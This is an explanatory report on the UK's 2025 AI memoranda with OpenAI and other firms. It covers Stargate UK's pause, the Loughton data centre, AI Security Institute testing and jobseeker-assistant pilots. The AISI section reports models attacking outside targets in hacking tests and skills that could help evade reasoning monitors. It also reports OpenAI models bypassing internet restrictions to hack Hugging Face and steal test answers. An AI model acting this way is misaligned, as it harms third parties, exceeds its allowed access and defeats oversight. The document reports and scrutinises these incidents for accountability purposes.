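The Ministry of Justice was still using ChatGPT in autumn 2026, as a specialist tool alongside Microsoft's products. Its *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a review of the justice plan's first year, described Copilot Chat as the ministry's "foundational offer" for all staff and ChatGPT Enterprise as a tool for complex reasoning, research, coding and specialist technical work. The ministry said that "ongoing evaluations" were informing its decisions about future deployment, but gave no results, no date for publishing them and no number of users.

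At about the same time, in late September, the government changed its guidance to civil servants on using chatbots. To save energy and money, it advised them to use AI only when necessary, to keep prompts few and short, and to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do instead. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the guidance also recommended lighter models, such as GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking. This fitted badly with the ministry's reason for having ChatGPT, to help with complex work.

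Narayan, by then Minister for AI, had the guidance rewritten within days because it did not reflect the government's ambition to increase the use of AI. The new version puts more emphasis on using AI responsibly. Under it, officials are responsible for anything they produce with AI and should check for errors and bias, protect sensitive information and use the systems their departments provide. At the ministry, those systems include ChatGPT for staff who have a licence.

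The first year of the contract ended on 30 September 2026. The ministry had the option to extend it for another year, but does not appear to have announced whether it did so or how many licences it now pays for. Its plan required ChatGPT to show tangible value before any extension, and the ministry has not published evidence of that value.

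## The Stargate UK data centre project

In the infrastructure part of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed only to help identify ways to meet the government's goals for AI data centres. Eight weeks after signing, it went further and announced Stargate UK, a project with two partners, a site and a specified number of chips. The project is the best available test of that part of the agreement. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, with no sign that any of the chips had been installed.

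### The September 2025 announcement

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, to coincide with President Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI's partners in the project were Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips (GPUs) used to train and run AI models, and Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the computing power. The project is named after Stargate, OpenAI's much larger data centre programme in the United States.

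According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the project would let the company's models run on computers in Britain for customers who need their data to stay under British jurisdiction, for example in public services, finance, research and national security. OpenAI called this "sovereign" capacity. Here the word means that the data centres and their operator are British, while the models and chips come from two American companies.

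The partners expected to use several sites but named only one, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that already had data centres. On the same day the government made Cobalt Park part of a new AI Growth Zone in the North East.

OpenAI wrote that Stargate UK "follows" the July memorandum, a closer connection than anyone has shown for the Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT licences. But OpenAI also presented the project as the latest step in OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want domestic AI infrastructure, so it might have proposed something similar without the memorandum.

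### What OpenAI committed itself to

OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. The term comes from energy and mining, where a customer agrees in advance to buy a producer's output. Here, the output is computing power. Nscale would secure the site and electricity, buy and install the chips, and rent them to OpenAI, normally for a fixed number of years.

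A signed offtake contract helps a company like Nscale borrow, because lenders are more willing to finance chips and buildings that a customer has already agreed to rent. The contract also puts obligations on the owner. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, notes that data centre operators sometimes have to compensate customers for late delivery.

OpenAI had not signed such a contract for Stargate UK. It had said it would look into signing one, for anywhere from zero to 8,000. It could keep its word by negotiating with Nscale for a few months and then not signing. The partners announced no price or contract length, and OpenAI never disclosed how much it might invest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

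Public bodies described the plan in firmer terms. The North East Combined Authority told residents in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025) that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". Eight days later, DSIT said in the UK government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* that up to 8,000 chips would be "deployed early next year" in the first phase. It also expected building work in the Growth Zone to start within weeks, but this may not have referred to Stargate UK, because the zone includes a separate site near Blyth.

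Nscale (2025) announced an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in the UK. This is the sum of 23,040 for a separate project with Microsoft, 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service, and the full 31,000 for Stargate UK. More than half of it therefore depended on OpenAI expanding a first phase that it had not yet agreed to rent. The government rounded the total up to 60,000 and counted it as half of the 120,000 Nvidia GPUs planned across the country.

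### The £31 billion package

The British and American governments announced the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during the state visit. Alongside it, technology companies pledged investments in Britain that the British government valued at more than £31 billion. The same press release included Stargate UK, but the £31 billion was not for OpenAI's project alone.

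The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists pledges of £22 billion from Microsoft, £5 billion from Google, £1.5 billion from the cloud company CoreWeave and £1.4 billion from the software company Salesforce. AI Pathfinder, BlackRock and Scale AI together pledged about another £1.5 billion. These pledges already add up to about £31.4 billion. The government named OpenAI among the companies behind its investment total, but gave no figure for OpenAI or Stargate UK.

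Stargate UK does not account for the North East's different headline figure of £30 billion either. The investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to the site near Blyth, and the other £20 billion was hoped-for investment from future partners. The combined authority described Stargate UK as separate from Blackstone's investment.

The Tech Prosperity Deal rested on an informal memorandum between the two governments and fell through almost immediately because of disputes over food standards, online safety rules and digital taxes, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Talks restarted in early 2026 but were only partly revived by late October. The company pledges were not terms of the deal, so the dispute did not cancel them. Kirkwood writes that companies have since "abandoned" pledges linked to the deal, a stronger claim than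 OpenAI's own account of Stargate UK.

### The pause and the reasons for it

The promised chips were not in place by the end of the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers*, Briefly's digest of press coverage from early April, reported that construction had not started and that OpenAI and Nscale were still negotiating.

On 9 April OpenAI confirmed it was pausing the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would continue to "explore" Stargate UK and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. It gave no date and did not specify what energy price or regulations would meet those conditions.

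Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park and no construction under way. The first phase may not have needed a new building, however, which weakens this evidence. Cobalt Park had about 35 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity, and its director had advertised "ready-to-use data centres". Nscale's project with Microsoft allowed 50MW for 23,040 GPUs. At that ratio, the first phase's 8,000 GPUs would need about 17MW, which could fit into the existing halls if enough of them were empty. The full 31,000 would need about 67MW, which would require expansion at Cobalt Park or elsewhere.

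#### Electricity prices

The cost of electricity is the more convincing of OpenAI's two stated reasons. Industrial users in Britain pay more than four times as much for electricity as those in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web. A data centre uses power around the clock, and Nscale would have had to pass the cost on to OpenAI in some form.

The extra cost of powering the project in Britain depends on its size. If power costs 20p per kilowatt-hour in Britain and 5p in America, round numbers chosen to match the reported ratio, running 8,000 GPUs would cost about £22 million a year more in Britain than in America, and running 31,000 would cost about £88 million more. Those are large sums for one site, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion the month before.

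The timing also counts against this explanation, because British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. Computer Weekly described energy costs as rising, so the problem may have worsened over the winter. But Stargate UK was for customers who needed computers in Britain, and a company that wanted the cheapest power would not have chosen Britain.

Grid connection is a separate problem from the price. The Next Web reported that requests for connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, with data centres accounting for about 75 gigawatts. A new connection takes three to eight years, while a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build. The wait for a connection could have stopped OpenAI from reaching 31,000 GPUs, but it explains the pause less well than the price does, because OpenAI complained about cost and the queue was already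 that long three months before the project was announced.

#### Copyright

OpenAI's statement referred only to "regulation", which the press took to mean the dispute over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The government had favoured allowing such training unless the copyright owner opted out, but most respondents to its consultation rejected this. In late March 2026, shortly before the pause, ministers adopted an interim position that did not give AI companies open access to copyrighted works, according to Computer Weekly.

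The copyright dispute has only a weak connection to Stargate UK, although the timing fits. The companies described a project for running OpenAI's models, while the dispute is about training them. The Next Web argued that owning or renting infrastructure in Britain could expose OpenAI to British copyright claims that it would not face over its American operations. That is possible, although OpenAI already had an office and millions of users in Britain.

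Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who follows AI policy, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" because the rest of Europe has its own AI rules and similar copyright disputes. He thought energy costs and overstretched global investment plans were more likely reasons.

#### Spending before a share listing

Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a stock market listing, which analysts expected as early as the last quarter of 2026. A company preparing to list has reason to avoid long rental contracts for projects with uncertain returns. Bill McCluggage, a former UK government deputy chief information officer, told Computer Weekly that the stated concerns were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press for more government support.

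Construction of OpenAI's American data centres continued, and the company still planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). But it had become more selective about which projects to pay for.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Norway. OpenAI had also used the Stargate name to market a 230MW data centre campus in Narvik, and had been negotiating with Nscale to rent about half of it. On 15 April, six days after the British pause, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that the talks had ended without an agreement and that Microsoft would rent the capacity.

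High electricity prices cannot explain what happened in Narvik, because industrial power in Norway costs less than a quarter of the British price. British copyright law is irrelevant there too. The two cases had in common OpenAI's finances and the need to agree terms with Nscale. OpenAI said it would still use computing power in Norway but would get it through Microsoft, an arrangement that made better use of OpenAI's existing $250 billion contract with Microsoft's cloud business.

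OpenAI announced no similar arrangement for Britain. Energy prices may explain this, or the company may have found too few customers who would pay extra for computers in Britain. Most likely, OpenAI was avoiding new long-term commitments, and expensive power made Stargate UK an easy one to drop. But its negotiations with Nscale are private, and a disagreement over price or delivery dates would fit the evidence about as well.

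### How far the plan had got

In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Cobalt Park was the only site the partners had named.

The lack of a visit suggests that the plan was at an early stage when ministers presented it as a major deal. It does not prove that the plan was never serious, because a company that rents computing power may leave inspections to the operator. Among the memorandum's few suggestions on infrastructure was that OpenAI might explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, and the company seems to have announced its participation in one before looking at the site.

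None of this breached the memorandum. OpenAI had done more than the text required by identifying a potential route to the government's infrastructure goals, naming a location in a Growth Zone and holding talks with a supplier, although these steps produced no computing power.

### The government's reply

The Next Web reported that the government called the pause disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. On 13 April an MP asked what DSIT would do to prevent companies from withdrawing more planned AI investment.

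Narayan answered on 28 April that investment decisions were for private companies. He wrote that the government was focusing on "continuing to create the right conditions for investment" in AI data centres and was still working with OpenAI and others to increase the country's computing capacity. He announced no new measures on electricity prices, grid connections or copyright, and did not say whether he accepted OpenAI's reasons.

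Narayan was right that the government could not make OpenAI rent chips. But ministers had been much keener to associate themselves with such decisions in September, when the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary both promoted the package as evidence of the government's success. DSIT had presented a private company's option to rent chips as part of a national plan.

### Nscale's supercomputer in Loughton

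Nscale had a second British project, a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, that did not involve OpenAI. Neither the July memorandum nor the pause of Stargate UK determined what happened to it. The two projects are easy to confuse because they shared a builder and appeared in the same announcements. Stan's summary of the Guardian's reporting, for example, describes the unvisited Stargate site and then a "scaffolding yard", which was the Loughton site.

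Nscale (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had bought the site and would have it running in the last quarter of 2026. It planned 50MW of capacity, with room to grow to 90MW and to house up to 45,000 GPUs. The site was the first part of a promised $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) investment in British data centres over three years. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said it showed "real confidence" in the government's plans.

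Nscale changed the date in September 2025, when Microsoft became the main customer. It announced that month that the first 23,040 chips would be delivered in the first quarter of 2027. The Guardian later found a scaffolding yard at the site and no evidence of construction. Eastern Eye reported in spring 2026 that Nscale still wanted to convert an old scaffolding warehouse there, and had moved the timetable to early 2027 to get Nvidia's latest processors. Loughton Town Council was asking for proof that the data centre would not raise residents' electricity bills.

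The explanation about chips is believable, because Nscale's September plan specified a newer Nvidia model than its January one. It accounts for a delay of a few months, but not for an empty site in 2026, since a data centre normally takes at least 18 months to build. With that build time, even the revised date would have been hard to meet.

Electricity then became a bigger obstacle. By July 2026 Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90MW grid connection, but had learned that the power would not arrive in time for a 2027 opening, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. Nscale looked for ways to generate electricity on site and reportedly held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel cell maker. An Nscale spokesperson said the company remained "fully committed to the Loughton project".

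Delays like this are common. Sifted cited estimates from the research firm Sightline Climate that 26% of data centre capacity was late in 2025, and that 30–50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late too. Nscale's trouble with the grid is therefore weak evidence that it never meant to build. The January 2025 promise still looks careless, because Nscale gave a firm opening date for a site whose power supply it did not control.

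### Both projects in late 2026

At the end of September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the Loughton site might not have enough power until the next decade. Microsoft, the site's only publicly announced customer, pulled out in October.

*Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) attributed Microsoft's withdrawal to concerns about power supply. That is a reasonable guess, but Microsoft declined to comment and Reuters did not identify a reason, according to *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). The site now needs both a customer and a source of electricity. Nscale again said that it remained committed to the site, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026).

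Microsoft's withdrawal affects the £31 billion package more directly than OpenAI's pause did, because the government had included the Loughton supercomputer in Microsoft's £22 billion pledge but had attached no money to Stargate UK. The government never published a separate figure for Loughton, and Microsoft may still spend the full £22 billion elsewhere in Britain.

Stargate UK was still on hold in early December 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced a restart, a contract with Nscale or a new date. Of the 58,640 GPUs that Nscale announced in September 2025, 54,040 were for Stargate UK and Loughton, so 92% now have no confirmed customer.

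The pause also affects public bodies that already use OpenAI's products. Stargate UK would have allowed OpenAI's models to run on computers in the UK. The option OpenAI gave the Ministry of Justice lets it store data in the UK, but does not cover running the models there.

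## OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute

In the third part of the memorandum, OpenAI and the government agreed to learn more about what AI models can do and to understand and reduce the models' security risks. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was already doing this work. AISI, which moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in the 2026 reorganisation, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had over 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models, according to DSIT.

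Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build evidence about AI's risks to inform the government's decisions. AISI is not a regulator, and OpenAI and other developers work with it voluntarily.

### What each side provides

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) is the most detailed public account of the arrangement. It describes how AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The work began in May 2025 and continued until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

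OpenAI gave AISI access that customers do not get. AISI's researchers used unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. They saw OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the separate AI models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others in isolation. The two teams met about once a week.

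In return, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain the software that detects dangerous requests. AISI then tested the new version, and the process repeated. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker would probably have triggered enough warnings to be noticed and banned.

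AISI's post *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of its safeguards, but gives no figures. NIST, the American standards agency, also confirmed that the work had led to concrete security improvements. NIST's AI testing centre, the other partner in the work, found two further flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

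The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. AISI's special access helped it find problems that an outside attacker would have struggled to discover, so some of them may have posed little practical danger. Fixing them did not make the products secure either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

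### Cooperation before July 2025

OpenAI reached an agreement with AISI in June 2024, more than a year before the memorandum, according to Dataconomy (2024). The US AI Safety Institute signed a testing agreement with OpenAI that summer, and NIST said the institute planned to work closely with AISI on suggesting safety improvements. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the two institutes' joint testing of the model before its release in December 2024.

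The work on biological safeguards also started about two months before the memorandum. The parties had already agreed on the access and begun testing by the signing, though the work continued afterwards and some of the fixes probably came later. In its September post, published less than eight weeks after the signing, OpenAI credited its voluntary agreements with the two institutes and did not mention the memorandum.

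### The information sharing programme

The most specific new item in this part of the memorandum was a "technical information sharing programme", which the parties said they "may" develop. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*, however, reported that the partnership "will expand" through the programme.

There is no public sign that anyone set up the information sharing programme with OpenAI. AISI usually announces its partnerships. Its blog has posts on a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, work on voice AI with ElevenLabs in February 2026 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, but none on this programme.

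Narayan had a good opportunity to mention the programme in March 2026, when he was asked how AISI gets systematic information on incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure. He replied that AISI's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks", but named no programme and no procedure for reporting incidents.

OpenAI and AISI seem more likely to have continued exchanging information through their tests than to have created a separate programme. The programme could exist in private, since much of what it would cover is commercially or militarily sensitive, but the government had already named it in public, so confirming that it existed would have revealed very little. OpenAI may still have shared more than it did before July 2025, as the government's press release had promised, but neither side has published a comparison.

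The memorandum also suggested exploring joint safety research. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a funding consortium for research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. The project funds outside researchers, so a contribution from OpenAI would fit the suggestion of joint research but would not be an exchange of technical information.

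### The minister's "dozens" of fixes

Narayan's answer of 18 March 2026 contained only one figure, the "dozens" of issues that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "before releasing their models". The figure is plausible, because OpenAI alone had received more than a dozen reports from about three months of work on one type of risk, and AISI also tests Anthropic's models.

The exact claim is harder to check. Narayan did not specify whether he meant dozens for each company or for the two together, how serious the problems were, or over what period AISI had found them. In its account, OpenAI describes the kinds of fixes it made but does not say that it fixed every reported problem. "Before releasing" may also be slightly wrong for some of the problems, because OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and testing continued into August. Nine days after making the claim, Narayan replaced "dozens"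 with "a large number", which is too vague to check.

The government has also declined to publish the information that would settle these questions. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had been able to test the latest models from OpenAI and three other companies before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He said AISI aims to publish results where it can. There are good reasons to keep an unfixed vulnerability secret, but they apply less strongly to a yearly count of problems reported and fixed.

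### Tests of later models

AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models since the memorandum. In spring 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, and the model became the second to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

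The tests of GPT-6 Astra show more about the relationship, because OpenAI included AISI's findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model on 3 September. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In separate tests, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

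AISI also found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve much harder maths problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra also had more control over the reasoning it did write. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, since OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and said limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

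OpenAI released Astra the same day. Based on its own tests, it described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to stay within what its users and developers intend. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The two conclusions can both be right, because they come from different tests. But the summary of AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card did not include the comparison with earlier models, which was the least flattering result, possibly because AISI had not finished it.

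These tests gave the government and the public information about OpenAI's model that OpenAI's own evaluations had not. They also show the limits of a voluntary arrangement, in which OpenAI decides how long AISI can test a model and whether to release it.

### AISI's own incident

AISI had designed the Astra exercise in response to real cases of AI agents attacking open-source software, one of which had happened in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. AISI found no resulting harm.

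AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. It admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran, and promised to add one and to control internet access more tightly.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July and stopped the exercise within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI was reviewing the runs in the meantime, so it may not have known at first that an OpenAI model was involved. But six days is a long time for a partner to wait for such news, and the memorandum set no deadline for either side. OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testing, including how quickly the parties notify each other of incidents.

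### The Hugging Face incident and the committee's letter

On 21 July 2026, exactly a year after signing the memorandum, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in its own testing, in which its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosted data related to the test they were taking. The models had found an unknown software flaw and got around restrictions on their internet access, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reported that they stole the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

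Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to ask what the incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety. She asked what rules require companies to report such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked what the government had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident it was in the companies' testing before release. Her last question about the incident concerned voluntary commitments.

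The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who had written the Action Plan. He had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. Parliament's page for the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists no reply. Narayan does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

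The question about reporting was the most relevant to the memorandum, which does not require OpenAI to tell the government about incidents. The government's general approach does not clearly cover such incidents either. Narayan had said in April that the government prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use, but the Hugging Face incident happened during a company's internal test. An information sharing programme could have given officials a way to hear about such incidents early, even without a new law.

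On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed its July request for a meeting until that week. AISI was changing departments that summer, which may explain the delay.

### Whether the memorandum made a difference

OpenAI and the government delivered much more under this part of the memorandum than under the other two. AISI tested several OpenAI models, OpenAI fixed problems as a result, and both published some of the findings. By contrast, DSIT ran no trials, and Stargate UK produced no computing power. Unlike the rest of the agreement, the AISI work had a budget, specialist staff and people in both organisations whose job was to do it.

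The memorandum was probably not needed for any of this work. OpenAI had already been working with AISI for a year and had given it deep access to the safeguards of unreleased products. Both sides had reasons to continue, since OpenAI gets expert testing from people with knowledge of national security, and the government learns about models it cannot inspect without a developer's help.

The best argument for the memorandum is that it may have helped AISI get deeper access. In the Astra tests, AISI could read the model's own raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI's list of what it provided in 2025 mentioned only the reasoning of its monitors. That could be an improvement, but OpenAI may have offered this access for other reasons, including the incidents of July 2026. A list of what AISI could see before and after the signing would help show whether the memorandum made a difference, but Narayan declined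 to give Parliament this kind of information in January.

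## The agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Cohere

The government signed AI memoranda with five companies in 2025. Besides OpenAI, they were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Cohere, according to an answer Narayan gave in March 2026, published as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The loose, voluntary nature of OpenAI's agreement cannot alone explain why DSIT ran no trials with the company, because Anthropic's agreement is just as loose and GDS was running a pilot with Anthropic 13 months after it was signed.

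### Anthropic's memorandum

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed first, five months before OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Peter Kyle signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. In it, the two sides say they "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI could improve the way people find government information and services online. They also agreed to continue Anthropic's research with AISI. The memorandum lists further ideas on science, the AI supply chain, help for start-ups, and the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company compiles from data on how people use Claude.

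The Anthropic agreement has no budget, timetable or measure of success, and it includes the same awkward sentence about future procurement as OpenAI's. "Exploring" is, if anything, a weaker commitment than OpenAI's "identifying opportunities". The useful difference is that DSIT and Anthropic prioritised online government services, which GDS already ran, while most of the fields that DSIT and OpenAI listed belonged to other departments.

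Public bodies were using Anthropic's models before the agreement, as was the case with OpenAI. When Anthropic announced the memorandum, it gave the example of Swindon Borough Council, which had built a tool on Claude that makes complex documents easier to read for people with learning disabilities.

### How DSIT chose Anthropic for the jobseekers' assistant

DSIT held a competition for the pilot. The first public step was its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice published on 25 March 2025 that invited companies to a 30-minute webinar six days later. The department planned to follow the Action Plan's stages of scanning, piloting and scaling, and to decide at each stage whether to continue. The pilot would take place in 2025–26. If it proved valuable and feasible, a national service for all users would follow in 2026–27.

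DSIT also wrote that the scanning stage had consisted of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". It named no vendors, but of the five memoranda only Anthropic's existed at the time, so DSIT very probably meant that one. This supports the inference that the government saw such agreements as a step before pilots.

DSIT wanted companies that had developed their own large language models. It said the first tenders would not be relevant to consultancies and firms that integrate or license AI unless they joined another bidder.

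The competition opened on 18 August. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), DSIT asked for help to develop and pilot an AI companion inside the GOV.UK app, initially for people entering or re-entering work. Companies had until 12 September to bid, and DSIT would judge the bids on technical merit. It estimated that the contract would be worth £0 and run for a year from 1 October 2025, with a possible six-month extension.

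techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a briefing from the technology industry's trade association, described a 12-month pilot that the winner would run for free, with a "clear pathway to production deployment". Other firms could expect paid contracts for supporting work such as security, data engineering and evaluation. techUK acknowledged that the lack of payment limited who could take part. A company of Anthropic's size can lend engineers for a year in the hope of running a national service afterwards, but most small firms can't.

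Anthropic announced in January 2026 that DSIT had selected it for the GOV.UK assistant, which it called one of the first major outcomes of its work under the memorandum. The number of bidders and DSIT's scoring of them are not public. As of March 2026, DSIT's procurement register page for the *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) listed the two notices from 2025 but no award notice.

OpenAI could have bid too. The tender opened exactly four weeks after OpenAI signed its own memorandum, and the requirements suited it as well as they suited Anthropic. Whether it bid is unknown. This was the most obvious pilot for DSIT to run with a leading AI company that year, and a competitor won it, which may be part of why DSIT ran none with OpenAI.

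### What the assistant should do, and its pilot

According to Anthropic, the assistant is "agentic", meaning that it should guide people through a process as well as answer their questions. It should give personal career advice, help people get training, explain what support is available and direct them to the right service. It should also remember earlier conversations, so that people don't have to start again each time. Users would control what it remembers and could opt out. (GOV.UK Chat, which also uses Anthropic's models, is the subject of a separate trial.)

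Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside GDS staff so that the government could eventually maintain the system without them. That is a sensible goal for the software around the model, but the government can't maintain Claude itself, because only Anthropic can retrain it or replace it with a new version.

FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported in January that the pilot would begin later in the year. An MP asked how the pilot might affect user satisfaction, the number of calls to government call centres and the accuracy of the information people received. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, answered on 16 March that GDS was running the pilot, that it would be "concluding soon", and that the government would then evaluate "the concept" (another entry in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2026).

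If the pilot began after the January announcement, it lasted a few months at most. That and Murray's reference to a concept suggest a small test of a prototype, well short of the year's work in the tender. But it was still a pilot, and a DSIT team was running it with Anthropic at about the time the department told Valliance that it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum.

The pilot may have cost the government money even though Anthropic worked for free. DSIT paid a consultancy, Mthree, £99,000 for cloud engineering on an initiative called GOV.UK Agents between 27 January and 31 March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The award notice does not mention Anthropic or jobseekers, but the initiative's name and the dates are consistent with the pilot.

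GDS does not appear to have published its evaluation by early December 2026, or said how many people used the assistant. The estimated contract period ended on 1 October, and the government does not seem to have announced an extension or the national service it had planned for 2026–27.

### A second assistant for jobseekers

In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, promised an AI assistant that would be a "job centre in your pocket". The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the jobcentres, would try it for three months. The assistant would help with careers and job applications at any hour.

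This was probably the "AI work assistant" in Work Hub, DWP's website for finding jobs and writing CVs. According to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*, the assistant uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, in accounts that DWP controls. DWP says it hosts and processes users' data in the UK and does not use it for benefit claims. It keeps anonymised records of chats for up to 24 months to check safety and quality.

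If processing in the UK includes running the model, DWP already has a leading American model on computers in Britain, which is what Stargate UK was meant to give OpenAI's customers. Amazon provided it through an ordinary cloud service, without needing a new data centre project.

It is unclear how the two assistants are related. Both use Claude to help jobseekers, and the government tried them within months of each other. DWP may have taken over the GDS concept after the spring pilot, or the two departments may have built similar tools separately, which would be odd for a programme meant to create one unified service.

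DWP's three-month trial should have ended by the autumn, but the department does not appear to have published any results. On 26 October the minister Baroness Sherlock said in UK Parliament's *Employment Schemes* (2026) that Work Hub was available to all working-age adults, whether or not they claimed benefits, and listed job searches, CVs and action plans among its functions. She did not mention the AI assistant, but the question was about overlap with jobcentres, not the trial.

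### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, founded in Britain. Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, signed its agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which was published on 11 December 2025. It is also voluntary, but DSIT drafted it more carefully than the OpenAI agreement.

The agreement lasts for 36 months. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts, which is presumably what the wording of the earlier agreements was meant to convey. The parties do not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later procurement, and they will not process personal data between them without a separate agreement. These terms address some of the complaints critics had made about OpenAI's deal five months earlier.

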